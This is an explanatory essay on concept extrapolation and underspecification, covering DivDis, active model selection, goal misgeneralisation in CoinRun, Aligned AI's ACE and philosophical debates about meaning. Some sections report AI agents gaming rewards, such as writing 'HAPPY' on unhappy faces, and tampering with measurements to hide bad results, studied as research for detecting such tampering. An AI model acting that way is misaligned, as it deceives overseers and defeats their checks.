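The bound is much higher because it also covers cases in which every head makes mistakes. It depends only weakly on the number of heads. At a mix rate of 0.5, going from 2 heads to 64 raises it from 36 to 63 labels. The gap $\Delta$ affects the bound far more, but choosing the second-best head does little harm when the gap is tiny.

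The bound doesn't apply to active querying, which selects the most disputed images rather than a random sample. One correct binary label can rule out at most half of the heads, so choosing among eight heads takes at least three labels. Three are enough only if each image splits the remaining heads evenly.

DivDis's ranking doesn't ensure that additional labels rule out more heads. With eight confident heads, any image that splits them four against four gets the highest score. If the 16 highest-scoring images all split the heads into the same two groups, labelling all 16 rules out no more heads than labelling one. Choosing the images one at a time, and ignoring heads that earlier labels have ruled out, would avoid this problem.

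### Disagreement in active learning

Active learning is the study of learners that choose which examples people should label. Much of its theory uses a rule stated in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014), that the learner requests a label only if it can't infer that label from what it already knows. If all the hypotheses that fit so far call an image a cow, and one of them is correct, the learner doesn't need to ask about that image. *Activized Learning* (2011) analyses a basic algorithm whose improvement over ordinary learning comes entirely from requesting labels only for examples on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. In the long run, this algorithm has an advantage whenever more sophisticated methods of this kind do.

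Query by committee is a well-known practical method that trains several classifiers on the same labels, then requests a label for the example on which they disagree most. DivDis's active querying does this with its heads as the committee. The main difference is that DivDis also trains the heads to disagree. Lee and colleagues note that their mutual information term resembles a common criterion for choosing examples in active learning, but they use it to train the models.

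How much this kind of querying saves depends on the disagreement coefficient, which *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) defines as

$$\theta=\sup_{r>0}\frac{\Pr\big(X\in\mathrm{DIS}(h^*,r)\big)}{r}.$$

Here $h^*$ is the best hypothesis, and $\mathrm{DIS}(h^*,r)$ is the set of examples on which hypotheses that differ from $h^*$ on at most a share $r$ of the data disagree with each other. A small $\theta$ means hypotheses close to the best one disagree only in a small region, so the learner can concentrate its questions there.

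If the animal and background classifiers are the only candidates, $\theta=1$, the lowest possible value when candidates disagree on any image. Suppose instead that the candidates are all of the roughly one million labellings of 20 target images. Each labelling that differs from the correct one on a single image is at distance $1/20$ from it, but together these labellings differ from it on all 20 images, so $\theta=20$. No image's label can be inferred from the others, so a person would have to label every image. The choice takes few human labels because the diversify stage reduces the million labellings to two.

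*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) shows that, if some hypothesis is perfect and $\theta$ is bounded, the number of labels grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required. The cost rises sharply when even the best hypothesis makes mistakes. If its error is $\nu$ and the learner has to come within $\varepsilon$ of it, a bound quoted in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) contains the factor

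$$\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this factor is about 5 when the best hypothesis is perfect and about 105 when it is wrong 10% of the time.

### Choosing from a large pool of models

*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to collections of pretrained models. In tests on 18 collections with over 1,500 models in total, its method, Model Selector, reduced the number of labels needed to find the best model by up to 94% compared with the strongest alternative.

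Model Selector tracks the probability that each model is the best. Whenever a model predicts a label correctly, its probability is multiplied by $(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon$, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule under the assumption that each label contradicts the best model with probability $\epsilon$. With two equally likely heads and $\epsilon=0.1$, one label on an image where the heads disagree gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the head that matches it, and a second label matching the same head raises the odds to 81 to 1.

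Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, argue that this rule ignores useful information in how the models agree and disagree. Their method, CODA, estimates how often each model confuses each pair of categories. It starts by treating the models' combined prediction as the truth, then repeatedly selects the example whose human label should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. On more than half of the 26 tasks they tested, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels.

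Kay and colleagues also tested the committee approach, which asks for labels on the examples where the models disagree most and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on them. Over the first 100 labels, this did worse than labelling randomly chosen examples on 14 of the 26 tasks. With many models, accuracy on the most disputed examples can be a misleading guide to overall accuracy. Choosing examples by disagreement worked much better when CODA's own probability model interpreted the answers, so the problem may lie more in how the committee method scores the answers than in which examples it asks about.

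CODA starts from the candidates' consensus, which could be a disadvantage for concept extrapolation. If six of eight candidates classify by background, the combined prediction for a cow on sand is "camel", and CODA initially favours the background classifiers. Human labels can correct this, but only once they outweigh the consensus. CODA did worse than labelling randomly chosen examples on four tasks, including Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from several hospitals. On another task, a test of grammar, it came to favour a model that gave every sentence the same label, because it had overestimated how balanced the data were.

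The best hypothesis also depends on how "best" is defined. On a dataset of online comments, the model with the highest average accuracy correctly classified 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one. A developer who cares about accuracy on the worst group would not want a procedure that picks this model, even if the procedure needed very few labels.

### Weighting heads and describing mistakes

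Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn, who developed DivDis with Huaxiu Yao, have since worked on two other ways of using a person's answers. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keep all the heads and change how much each one counts. Their method, HyRe, gives head $k$ the weight

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-\mathcal{L}_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathcal{L}_j}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is usually the number of labelled examples that the head got wrong. Each mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. With two heads, one label on a disputed image gives weights of 73% and 27%, and three labels for the same head give 95% and 5%. In Model Selector's terms, HyRe treats each label as if it had a 27% chance of being misleading.

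Counting each head's mistakes limits the effect of a wrong label. If $\mathcal{L}_k$ were the cross-entropy, a head that gave a wrong label a probability of 0.001 would lose 99.9% of its weight relative to a head that gave it a probability of 1. In one test with ten labels, counting mistakes gave 71.3% accuracy and cross-entropy gave 62.3%.

The researchers mainly used HyRe with reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. They attached 100 heads to one such model, relying on random differences between the heads instead of training them to disagree. On a standard benchmark, the original model scored 88.4%. HyRe did worse with one label for each type of task, scoring 86.5%, but reached 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. Always using the best single head would have given 91.8%.

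They also compared ways of choosing which examples to label. "Entropy" picks the example for which the weighted average of the heads is least certain. BALD subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual heads from the uncertainty of that weighted average, which leaves the part that comes from disagreement between the heads. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Labels | Random | Entropy | BALD |
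|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| 1 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| 10 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| 40 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 89.0 |

Active querying never gained more than about a point here, whereas in the DivDis experiment one actively chosen label replaced 32 random ones. This is probably because HyRe's 100 heads overlap and differ in many small ways, so almost any example gives a little information, but no single example is enough to choose between them.

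*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) lets people correct a classifier in words. It shows images the classifier got right next to images it got wrong, and asks the user to complete the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it", for example with "forest". It then uses the image-and-text model CLIP to divide the training images of the relevant class into those that match the description and those that don't. Finally, it retrains the classifier's last layer to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worse.

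This study used 26 human participants, whereas the DivDis experiments used stored labels. The participants were not experts and spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy averaged 69.8%, compared with 63.4% for ordinary training, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy averaged 83.7%, compared with 65.8% for the best ordinary baseline. These figures use each participant's most successful phrase, and identifying that phrase requires group labels.

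A short phrase can give a program more information than a single label, but like JTT and Group DRO, this method needs labelled examples that break the correlation. If the correlation were complete, the classifier would make almost no mistakes on source images, so a user would have almost none to describe. Words could still help a person choose between heads if the program showed images on which the heads disagree.

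### When the choice goes wrong

DivDis always returns the head with the highest score, even if no head matches the intended concept. Suppose the two heads are the mixtures that D-BAT can end up with, "cow or grass" and "cow and grass", which each classify about half of the disputed images correctly. If a person labels a single image of a cow on sand, the first head gets a perfect score and DivDis returns it.

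One label is therefore enough to choose between two heads, but it takes more to reveal that both are wrong. If both kinds of image are equally common, labels for five random disputed images would all favour the same one of these heads about 6% of the time, and labels for ten would do so about 0.2% of the time. If the winning head matches only nine of 16 labels, that suggests the diversify stage failed to find the concept. A developer could set a minimum score, although DivDis's published procedure doesn't include one.

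With active querying, humans also don't check the images on which the heads agree. If both heads classify horses in fields as cows, labels on disputed images won't expose the mistake, but labels on a few random images might. It would therefore be sensible to choose some of the images to label at random.

On four datasets with natural changes between training and test data, HyRe's reweighting of the heads did not improve on a plain average. Its developers suggest that the right behaviour may have been outside the range the heads covered. On Camelyon17, HyRe did better than fine-tuning with 4 or 8 labels, but fine-tuning overtook it with more labels because it can learn something that none of the heads had learned.

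The images on which heads disagree most may also be strange ones, such as a blurred photograph or a picture of two animals, and a human's label for them may be little better than a guess. Some Clarify participants had trouble with the Waterbirds images, and one described the classifier's failures as "motion blur or can't make out a real bird".

Some scoring rules make this worse. If every head gives an unreadable image a 50% chance of being a cow, their average is as uncertain as it can be, so the entropy rule will select it. BALD and DivDis both score it zero because the heads agree. Neither helps if the heads confidently disagree about an image that a person can't read. A simple precaution would be to choose at random among clearly disputed images, rather than choosing the most disputed ones, and to let people skip an image.

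Sometimes the image is clear but the person doesn't know enough to label it. Most people can recognise a cow in a desert, but only a radiologist can reliably label a chest X-ray that shows no drain. If labels are right 60% of the time, about 65 labels on disputed images reduce the risk of choosing the wrong head to 5%, but if they are right only half the time, no number of labels is enough. These calculations assume that a correct label exists, which is doubtful for some concepts.

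Even a correct choice may later prove incomplete. Researchers knew that CelebA classifiers confuse blond hair with gender, but participants in the Clarify study found that the classifiers also often misclassified people with "dirty blonde" or "bleach blond" hair. A head that separates hair colour from gender could still leave open whether bleached hair counts as blond, because nobody asked about that when choosing the head.

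Keeping the rejected heads, as HyRe does, lets the developer return to one of them if later labels support it. This helps only if one of the old heads makes the new distinction. The diversify stage trained them to disagree about an earlier set of images, so a new distinction will often require collecting new unlabelled images, training new heads and asking people for more labels. The developer can still use the first round of labels by adding them to the source data.

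## From image classifiers to rewards, agents and language models

Armstrong told Filan that his group began with image classifiers to get practical experience, not because classifying images was especially relevant to the problem. In the same interview, he described a version of the happy and sad faces example in which the system makes the images itself and gets a reward for each "happy" one. At first, the word on the image always matches the expression. Then the system becomes able to change the word, and can get rewards by writing "HAPPY" across unhappy faces. This is a small case of value splintering caused by the system's own actions.

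A classifier doesn't affect how often the word and the expression conflict, but an agent can. An agent that writes "HAPPY" on every image creates a conflict on every unhappy face, so the mix rate depends on what the agent has learned to do. A developer can't estimate this rate from images collected before the agent had this ability. Those images contain no conflicts, which DivDis, D-BAT and ACE need for training. The developer first has to let the agent explore, or simulate what it might do.

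Exploring can do harm because an agent may act on a mistake before anyone corrects it, whereas people can often correct a mislabelled photograph before the error matters. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. He reports that the training data showed pedestrians only in crosswalks and that she was crossing outside one.

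Greater ability doesn't necessarily help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system better at predicting the results of its actions also pursues a wrong goal more competently.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

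Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write it in terms of two rewards, $R$ for getting the coin and $R'$ for reaching the right-hand end. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training levels, $\mathcal{E}'$ the levels with moved coins, $\pi$ the agent's behaviour and $\pi^R$ the best behaviour for reward $R$. Then

$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}\quad\text{but}\quad\pi|_{\mathcal{E}'}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'}\not\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

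The two rewards are analogous to the animal and background classifiers because they lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards.

An agent can also miss the coin because it is incompetent. To distinguish incompetence from pursuit of the wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues asked whether a path was more likely to come from an agent pursuing some goal or from a fixed rule without one. In a small grid maze, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random from any other starting point. This calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses a broader definition that includes systems trained without reinforcement learning, but requires the system to be able to achieve the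 intended goal in the new situation.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. These levels serve the same purpose as labelled photographs of cows on sand, so a developer can use this remedy only if they already know which two features to separate.

Goals other than "go right" and "get the coin" also fitted the training levels. The agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were highest beside the end wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An agent pursuing the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. The same training run had therefore given the actor and the critic different goals, both of them wrong.

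In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the developers wanted lines or yellow things, and the rewards during training fit either goal.

### Aligned AI's CoinRun result

In 2023, Aligned AI announced that ACE had overcome the problem. The paper by Armstrong and colleagues has the subtitle "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation" and describes the following procedure:

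1. The ACE agent trains on levels with the coin at the end and records which situations bring a reward. Each record consists of the last two images of the game and a grey bar that encodes the agent's action.
2. It explores 50 levels with moved coins, heading mostly right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. It gets no rewards there.
3. ACE compares the new images with the old records and produces two reward functions, $R_0$ for reaching the right-hand end and $R_1$ for getting the coin.
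4. A person sees one high-scoring image for each function and picks the one that shows the intended goal.
5. The agent trains for 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using $R_1$ as its reward.

A "prudent" version of the agent maximises the average of $R_0$ and $R_1$ instead of asking a human to choose between them. Maximising an average can lead an agent to neglect one goal if the other yields more reward, as with the happy people and the videos. Here the agent can get each reward only once per level, so it can't make up for a missed coin by collecting more of the other reward.

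Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 new levels. The baseline chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

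Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent, but that figure compares the gains in the right-hand column. ACE's rate of getting the coin was 12.57 percentage points higher than the standard agent's. The standard agent missed the coin in 41% of levels and ACE in 28%, so ACE removed a little under a third of the failures, which is a real improvement but not enough to justify the word "solving".

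The remaining failures are hard to interpret. Some levels may be too difficult for any agent trained this way, and the paper gives no score for an agent trained with the true reward on levels with moved coins. It also doesn't report how often ACE missed the coin by running to the end and how often by dying. It describes a level where the ACE agent goes back for the coin while the standard agent keeps jumping against the wall, but that is a single example. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies similar failures in mazes, has a better check because it also scores each agent on the unintended goal, which is not used for training. An agent that does badly on the intended goal and well on the unintended one has misgeneralised, while one that does badly on both may lack the ability.

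With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels could shift each score by only about half a point. Random differences between training runs could matter more, and the paper doesn't report how many times the researchers trained each agent.

The paper calls ACE "a proprietary algorithm" and doesn't say how it works, so nobody outside the company could have repeated the experiment from it. Daniels and colleagues published a loss for ACE two years later, but they tested it on classifiers, not on CoinRun. Nobody seems to have published an independent reproduction of the CoinRun result. The scores also can't be compared with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

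The new levels gave no rewards, so the images alone couldn't show which goal the developers meant. In the paper, a person chooses between the two goals. Press coverage understated this human role. Kahn reported that ACE forms two hypotheses about its objective and then tests which best accounts for the new data. Armstrong and colleagues say the agent will eventually be able to choose for itself, but they leave this to later papers.

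Mistakes during exploration also did unusually little harm. An agent that falls into lava in a video game loses only a level, so ACE could collect its target data from 50 unfamiliar levels before anyone had decided which goal was right. Armstrong told Kahn that ACE already made good progress with half as many levels. But a car or a robot may have to handle its first unfamiliar case correctly, unless its developers can produce such cases in a simulator.

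### Agents that ask for help

An agent could also ask for help while it acts. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent was trained on levels with the coin at the end and could ask an "expert" for its next move. The expert, which stood in for a human supervisor, was a second agent trained on levels where the coin had been moved.

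They first had the agent ask for help whenever it was unsure which move to make, using five measures of uncertainty. With each measure, the agent got the coin more often than it did alone. But it made most of its requests after reaching the right-hand wall, and it rarely asked when it came to the coin. One would expect this from an agent that has learned a single goal, because its uncertainty is about how to reach the end of the level, and a coin in the middle gives it no reason to hesitate.

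Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what training scenes look like and flags any that differ too much. It did better when given the agent's internal representation of a scene than when given the raw image. But the requests for help it triggered had no apparent connection with the coin, and an agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well. Asking at random also clearly beat the five uncertainty measures, probably because it brought in the expert earlier in the level.

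To see how much room for improvement was left, the researchers trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. The program that received the game's images asked in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation, and it asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of time steps) than when it was absent (13.4%). It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

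Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, though they inferred this indirectly, from when the program asked. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, which suggests that an agent can retain some information about the coin after training. Still, if an agent's internal state contains little information about the coin, no method that uses only that state can reliably distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". A developer who adds several heads to a trained agent may therefore get several versions of the same goal. ACE avoided this problem in CoinRun by working from the game's images.

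Learning two rewards could also improve the timing of requests for help. The "coin" reward and the "right-hand end" reward diverge as soon as the agent reaches a coin in the middle of a level, so an agent that tracked both could ask before running past it. Trinh and colleagues didn't test this. Their expert also supplied only one move at a time, and the agent didn't learn from it, whereas in the ACE experiment one answer about the goal changed the agent's behaviour in every later level.

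Several of the same researchers later built a larger benchmark, described in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). It tests a "novice" that must decide at every step whether to act or hand control to an expert. The novice has mastered its training tasks but encounters the expert and the unfamiliar tasks only at test time. Each step of expert control subtracts $\alpha\bar{R}$ from the reward, where $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, then $\bar{R}=0.1$. Leaving the whole task to the expert then gives a net reward of 5 points with $\alpha=0.5$ and zero with $\alpha=1$.

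Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments and trained more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal policy that had trained on the test tasks with the expert present. They didn't use human judgement as the upper limit, because people find it difficult to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help. That is also a problem for any plan in which a supervisor watches an agent and steps in when it seems confused.

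The benchmark tests whether a novice can recognise when a task is beyond its ability. An agent with an ambiguous goal may be able to carry out either version of it, so good results on the benchmark wouldn't show that agents notice when their goal has become ambiguous.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train chatbots to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Suppose that in every pair of answers used to train the reward model, people preferred the more accurate answer, which was also the longer one. A reward for length would then fit people's choices just as well as a reward for accuracy. If the reward model learned length, training would teach the chatbot to write longer and longer answers, including long, inaccurate ones that the two rewards would score differently.

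A natural precaution is to train several reward models and watch for disagreement. Daniels and colleagues mention two existing uses of such ensembles. One is to treat disagreement as a measure of uncertainty and use it to help choose which comparisons to show people. The other is to limit over-optimisation, in which a system finds answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Both uses work only if the models rely on different features. Reward models that differ only in their random starting weights may all learn to reward length, just as separately trained networks all learned the digit in Shah and colleagues' joined pictures. They would then all give a long, inaccurate answer a high score, and the developer would get no warning. Random variation can still help, since the best of HyRe's 100 heads beat the original reward model.

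If a developer trained the ensemble with DivDis or ACE instead, one head might give higher scores to longer answers and another to more accurate ones. A person could then choose between the heads by judging a pair of answers in which the shorter one was right. Daniels and colleagues didn't try this.

With a language model, the question could also be a sentence. Armstrong suggested to Kahn that developers might one day combine something like ACE with a language model that puts the learned objective into words. Answering "Should I prefer longer answers or more accurate ones?" is easier than comparing two long texts. But the description would have to be correct, and a head that had learned some mixture of length and accuracy might have no correct short description.

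### Detecting false measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE and DivDis to language models, on a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, a problem like that of the gas detectors. Each example includes several measurements of whether an agent achieved a good result. The measurements are always accurate in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted examples, which are harder, the agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad result. The task is to tell real positives from fake ones.

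The trusted examples fit two concepts, "the result is good" and "all the measurements indicate that the result is good". The two concepts agree on the trusted examples but diverge on the untrusted ones, so the trusted examples can serve as source data and the untrusted ones as target data.

Daniels and colleagues treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled for both ACE and DivDis. Some of the measurements that came with those examples are false, and a model trained to reproduce them would learn to classify fake positives as good. Ignoring the measurements also discards useful information, because a failed attempt at tampering may leave traces, such as measurements that contradict each other. Daniels and colleagues argue that concept extrapolation could be useful against an agent sophisticated enough never to leave such traces.

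The benchmark also makes it easy to choose between heads. Its agent never tampers when the result is good, so the two concepts can disagree only when the measurements are positive and the result is bad. ACE therefore trained its heads to disagree only in that direction. The head that outputs "bad" in disputed cases is the one that detects tampering, so nobody has to label an untrusted example to find it. Normally a person would provide this information in the disambiguate stage. Here it comes from knowing how the agent behaves, which a developer would rarely know so exactly.

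Daniels and colleagues used two language models, CodeGen-350M for the "Diamond in a Vault" dataset and Pythia-1B for the "Generated Stories" dataset. They measured the AUC for ranking real positives above fake ones and averaged the results over eight random seeds.

An existing method that looks for evidence of tampering did best on both datasets, scoring 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 1% of it on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE did substantially better than the baselines but did not match the best method. DivDis also beat the baselines but scored lower than ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

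Small differences between these scores don't mean much, and "within 1%" is a weak basis for calling two methods equal, because the same method's score can change by 0.10 between papers. The benchmark's developers had reported only 0.95 and 0.86 for the same best method. Daniels and colleagues suspect that random starting weights and the order of the data explain the difference, and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

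ACE also had a favourable setting. Its lower bound on the mix rate was 0.1, which matched the share of untrusted examples that were fake positives (about 10%). A developer wouldn't know how often a real agent tampered. The untrusted examples were also harder throughout, as Daniels and colleagues point out, so the heads could have disagreed about difficult but honest examples instead of fake ones.

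The two language models have about 350 million and one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the CoinRun experiments didn't use a frontier model either. A larger model might represent "the result is good" more clearly, much as better pretraining helped networks to recognise birds. But it would probably also pick up many more unrelated differences between trusted and untrusted examples that its heads could disagree about.

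## Whether asking humans only relocates an arbitrary choice

The relocation objection has four premises:

1. Training leaves several hypotheses that fit the source data.
2. In some cases, nothing in the way people have used the concept so far favours one of these hypotheses.
3. In those cases, a person who answers is making a choice, because there is no fact to report.
4. That choice is no less arbitrary than the one the machine would have made.

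If all four premises are true, asking a person only moves an arbitrary choice from the machine to the person. The first premise describes underspecification and is hard to dispute. How plausible the other three seem depends on the concept, and differs greatly between cows, Newton's "mass" and "death".

### What people already meant by "cow"

The labels on the source photographs are a tiny part of how people have used the word "cow". People have herded cattle through dry country for thousands of years without doubting that the animals were cows. So past use of the concept settles whether to classify by the animal or the ground, even though the source data don't. The second premise is therefore false for the cow in the desert, and a person who labels it is passing on something they already knew.

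Asking several people separately can test whether their choices are arbitrary. If each person picked one of two labels at random, ten people would all agree only about once in 512 tries. Ten people shown a clear photograph of a cow in a desert would almost always agree. Such agreement is hard to explain if each person is choosing at random, but it doesn't prove that they are reporting a fact, since people can share a bias.

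The person also has to know what the labels are for. The developer knows whether the project is about animals or land use, but someone hired to label images may not.

### Kripke's doubt about past use

A sceptic could reply that past use doesn't settle even the easy cases. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke asks what fact about this person makes 125, rather than 5, the answer they ought to give to 68 + 57. Their past answers can't do this, and it isn't obvious that their habits can, since people also make some mistakes out of habit.

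This resembles the puzzle about green and grue, but Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke asks which rule someone was following.

If Kripke's sceptic is right, nothing in the past use of "cow" settles what to call a cow in a desert or even the next cow on grass, and nothing settles what 68 + 57 is. The relocation objection would then apply to every new use of every word, so it would not be a particular problem for concept extrapolation. It would also imply that 125 is an arbitrary answer to 68 + 57, which few people who make the objection would want to say.

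On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein responds that a person counts as meaning addition if their answers agree with their community's, and that there is no deeper fact about what they mean. This would be a good reason to ask people, because their shared responses would be part of what makes an answer correct, whereas a network's inductive bias would not. But it doesn't help when the community is divided.

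Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, have a less drastic response. They think the limits of meaning lead to Kripke's kind of scepticism only if one insists that a word's meaning must decide every possible case. They call a word clear if people know how to apply it in the situations where they actually use it, and precise if its application is settled in every possible situation. On their view, very few words outside mathematics are precise. "Cow" can therefore be clear when applied to cows in deserts, even if its application is unsettled in some much stranger case.

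### Open texture

Shapiro and Roberts take this view from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. A word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann's example is an animal that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The established use of "cat" doesn't determine whether this animal is a strange cat or a new species.

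Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People who disagree about who is tall can remove most of the vagueness by agreeing on a height. They can't fix open texture this way, because they don't know in advance where the gaps are.

Shapiro and Roberts quote a more realistic example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. Apart from cases like adoption, the woman who produces an egg, the woman who carries the foetus and the woman who raises the child used to be the same person. Medicine can now separate the first two, and Blackburn thinks it is pointless to ask which of the three is the "real" mother. This is the same phenomenon as model splintering, and it provides some plausible instances of the second premise.

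Such instances are easy to overcount, however, because a case that nobody foresaw may already have an answer. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, summarises Waismann as reasoning that no rules can cover all possible situations because we can't envisage them all. But people in the Middle Ages never envisaged a cow on the Moon, and it would still be a cow. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, makes the related criticism that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about what we know.

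For some words, science may supply that answer. Many philosophers hold that "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples people call gold, which turned out to be an atomic number of 79. On this view, there was already a right answer in 1700 about whether a strange yellow metal was gold, even though nobody could have known it. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view. They point out that people also classify for other purposes. For example, tomatoes go with lettuce in recipes and with oranges in biology. Scientific facts about tomatoes don't determine which of these purposes a developer had in mind.

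### How relativity divided "mass"

In Newton's physics, a body's mass multiplied by its velocity is its momentum, and the mass stays the same however fast the body moves. In special relativity, no single quantity does both jobs. A body's rest mass $m$ is the same for every observer, but its momentum at speed $v$ is

$$p=\frac{mv}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. To keep the rule that momentum is mass times velocity, one can define a "relativistic mass" $M=m/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, but this grows with speed.

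At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres per second, the two masses differ by five parts in a billion, so Newton's evidence fitted both about equally well, much as the source photographs fit both the animal and the background. At 60% of the speed of light, the two masses differ by 25%.

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that there is no fact about whether Newton meant rest mass or relativistic mass by "mass". He proposed that the word "partially denoted" both. On this account, a Newtonian sentence is true if true on both readings and false if false on both. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true on both. "A body's mass does not depend on its speed" is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass, so it is neither true nor false.

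Other philosophers reply that "mass" referred to rest mass all along, because Newtonians treated mass as a property of the body itself, the same for every observer. If they are right, "mass" is like "gold", and physicists discovered what it had always meant. The second and third premises hold for "mass" if Field is right.

Either way, physicists had reasons for their next choice. Strassler, a particle physicist, writes that people in his field now use only rest mass. One reason he gives is that relativistic mass doesn't generally preserve Newton's other rule, that force equals mass times acceleration. At 60% of the speed of light, the formula for momentum implies that a body resists a sideways push as if its mass were $1.25m$ and a forward push as if it were about $1.95m$. Relativistic mass equals only the first, so it preserves less of Newton's concept than it appears to.

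The choice was not unanimous. In *On Relativistic Mass*, Petkov describes a continuing controversy and disputes the translation of a letter in which Einstein advised against speaking of relativistic mass. But the two sides argue about which definition is more useful in the theory, so neither treats the choice as arbitrary.

### Death after the ventilator

Heart surgery showed that a patient's heart could stop without the patient dying. It was harder to settle whether a patient could be dead while their heart still beat. By the 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep oxygen in the blood of patients whose brains no longer worked, which kept their hearts beating.

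In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors should declare such patients dead. Its criteria included no response of any kind, no breathing or reflexes, and a flat recording of the brain's electrical activity, confirmed by a second examination at least a day later. The committee said the change was needed because keeping these patients on machines burdened families, hospitals and other patients who needed the beds, and because the old criteria caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplants.

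A third possible definition is the permanent loss of consciousness, which some philosophers prefer. The three definitions agree about ordinary corpses but come apart elsewhere:

| Patient | The heart has stopped | The whole brain has permanently stopped | Consciousness has permanently gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpse | dead | dead | dead |
| Heart-transplant patient during surgery | dead | alive | alive |
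| Patient on a ventilator with no brain function | alive | dead | dead |
| Patient in a permanent vegetative state | alive | alive | dead |

Everyone agrees that the patient in surgery is alive, so this case, like the cow in the desert, only shows that the old definition was a poor summary of what people meant. The patient on the ventilator is different, because people had always counted a warm body with a heartbeat as alive and someone whose brain had permanently stopped as dead.

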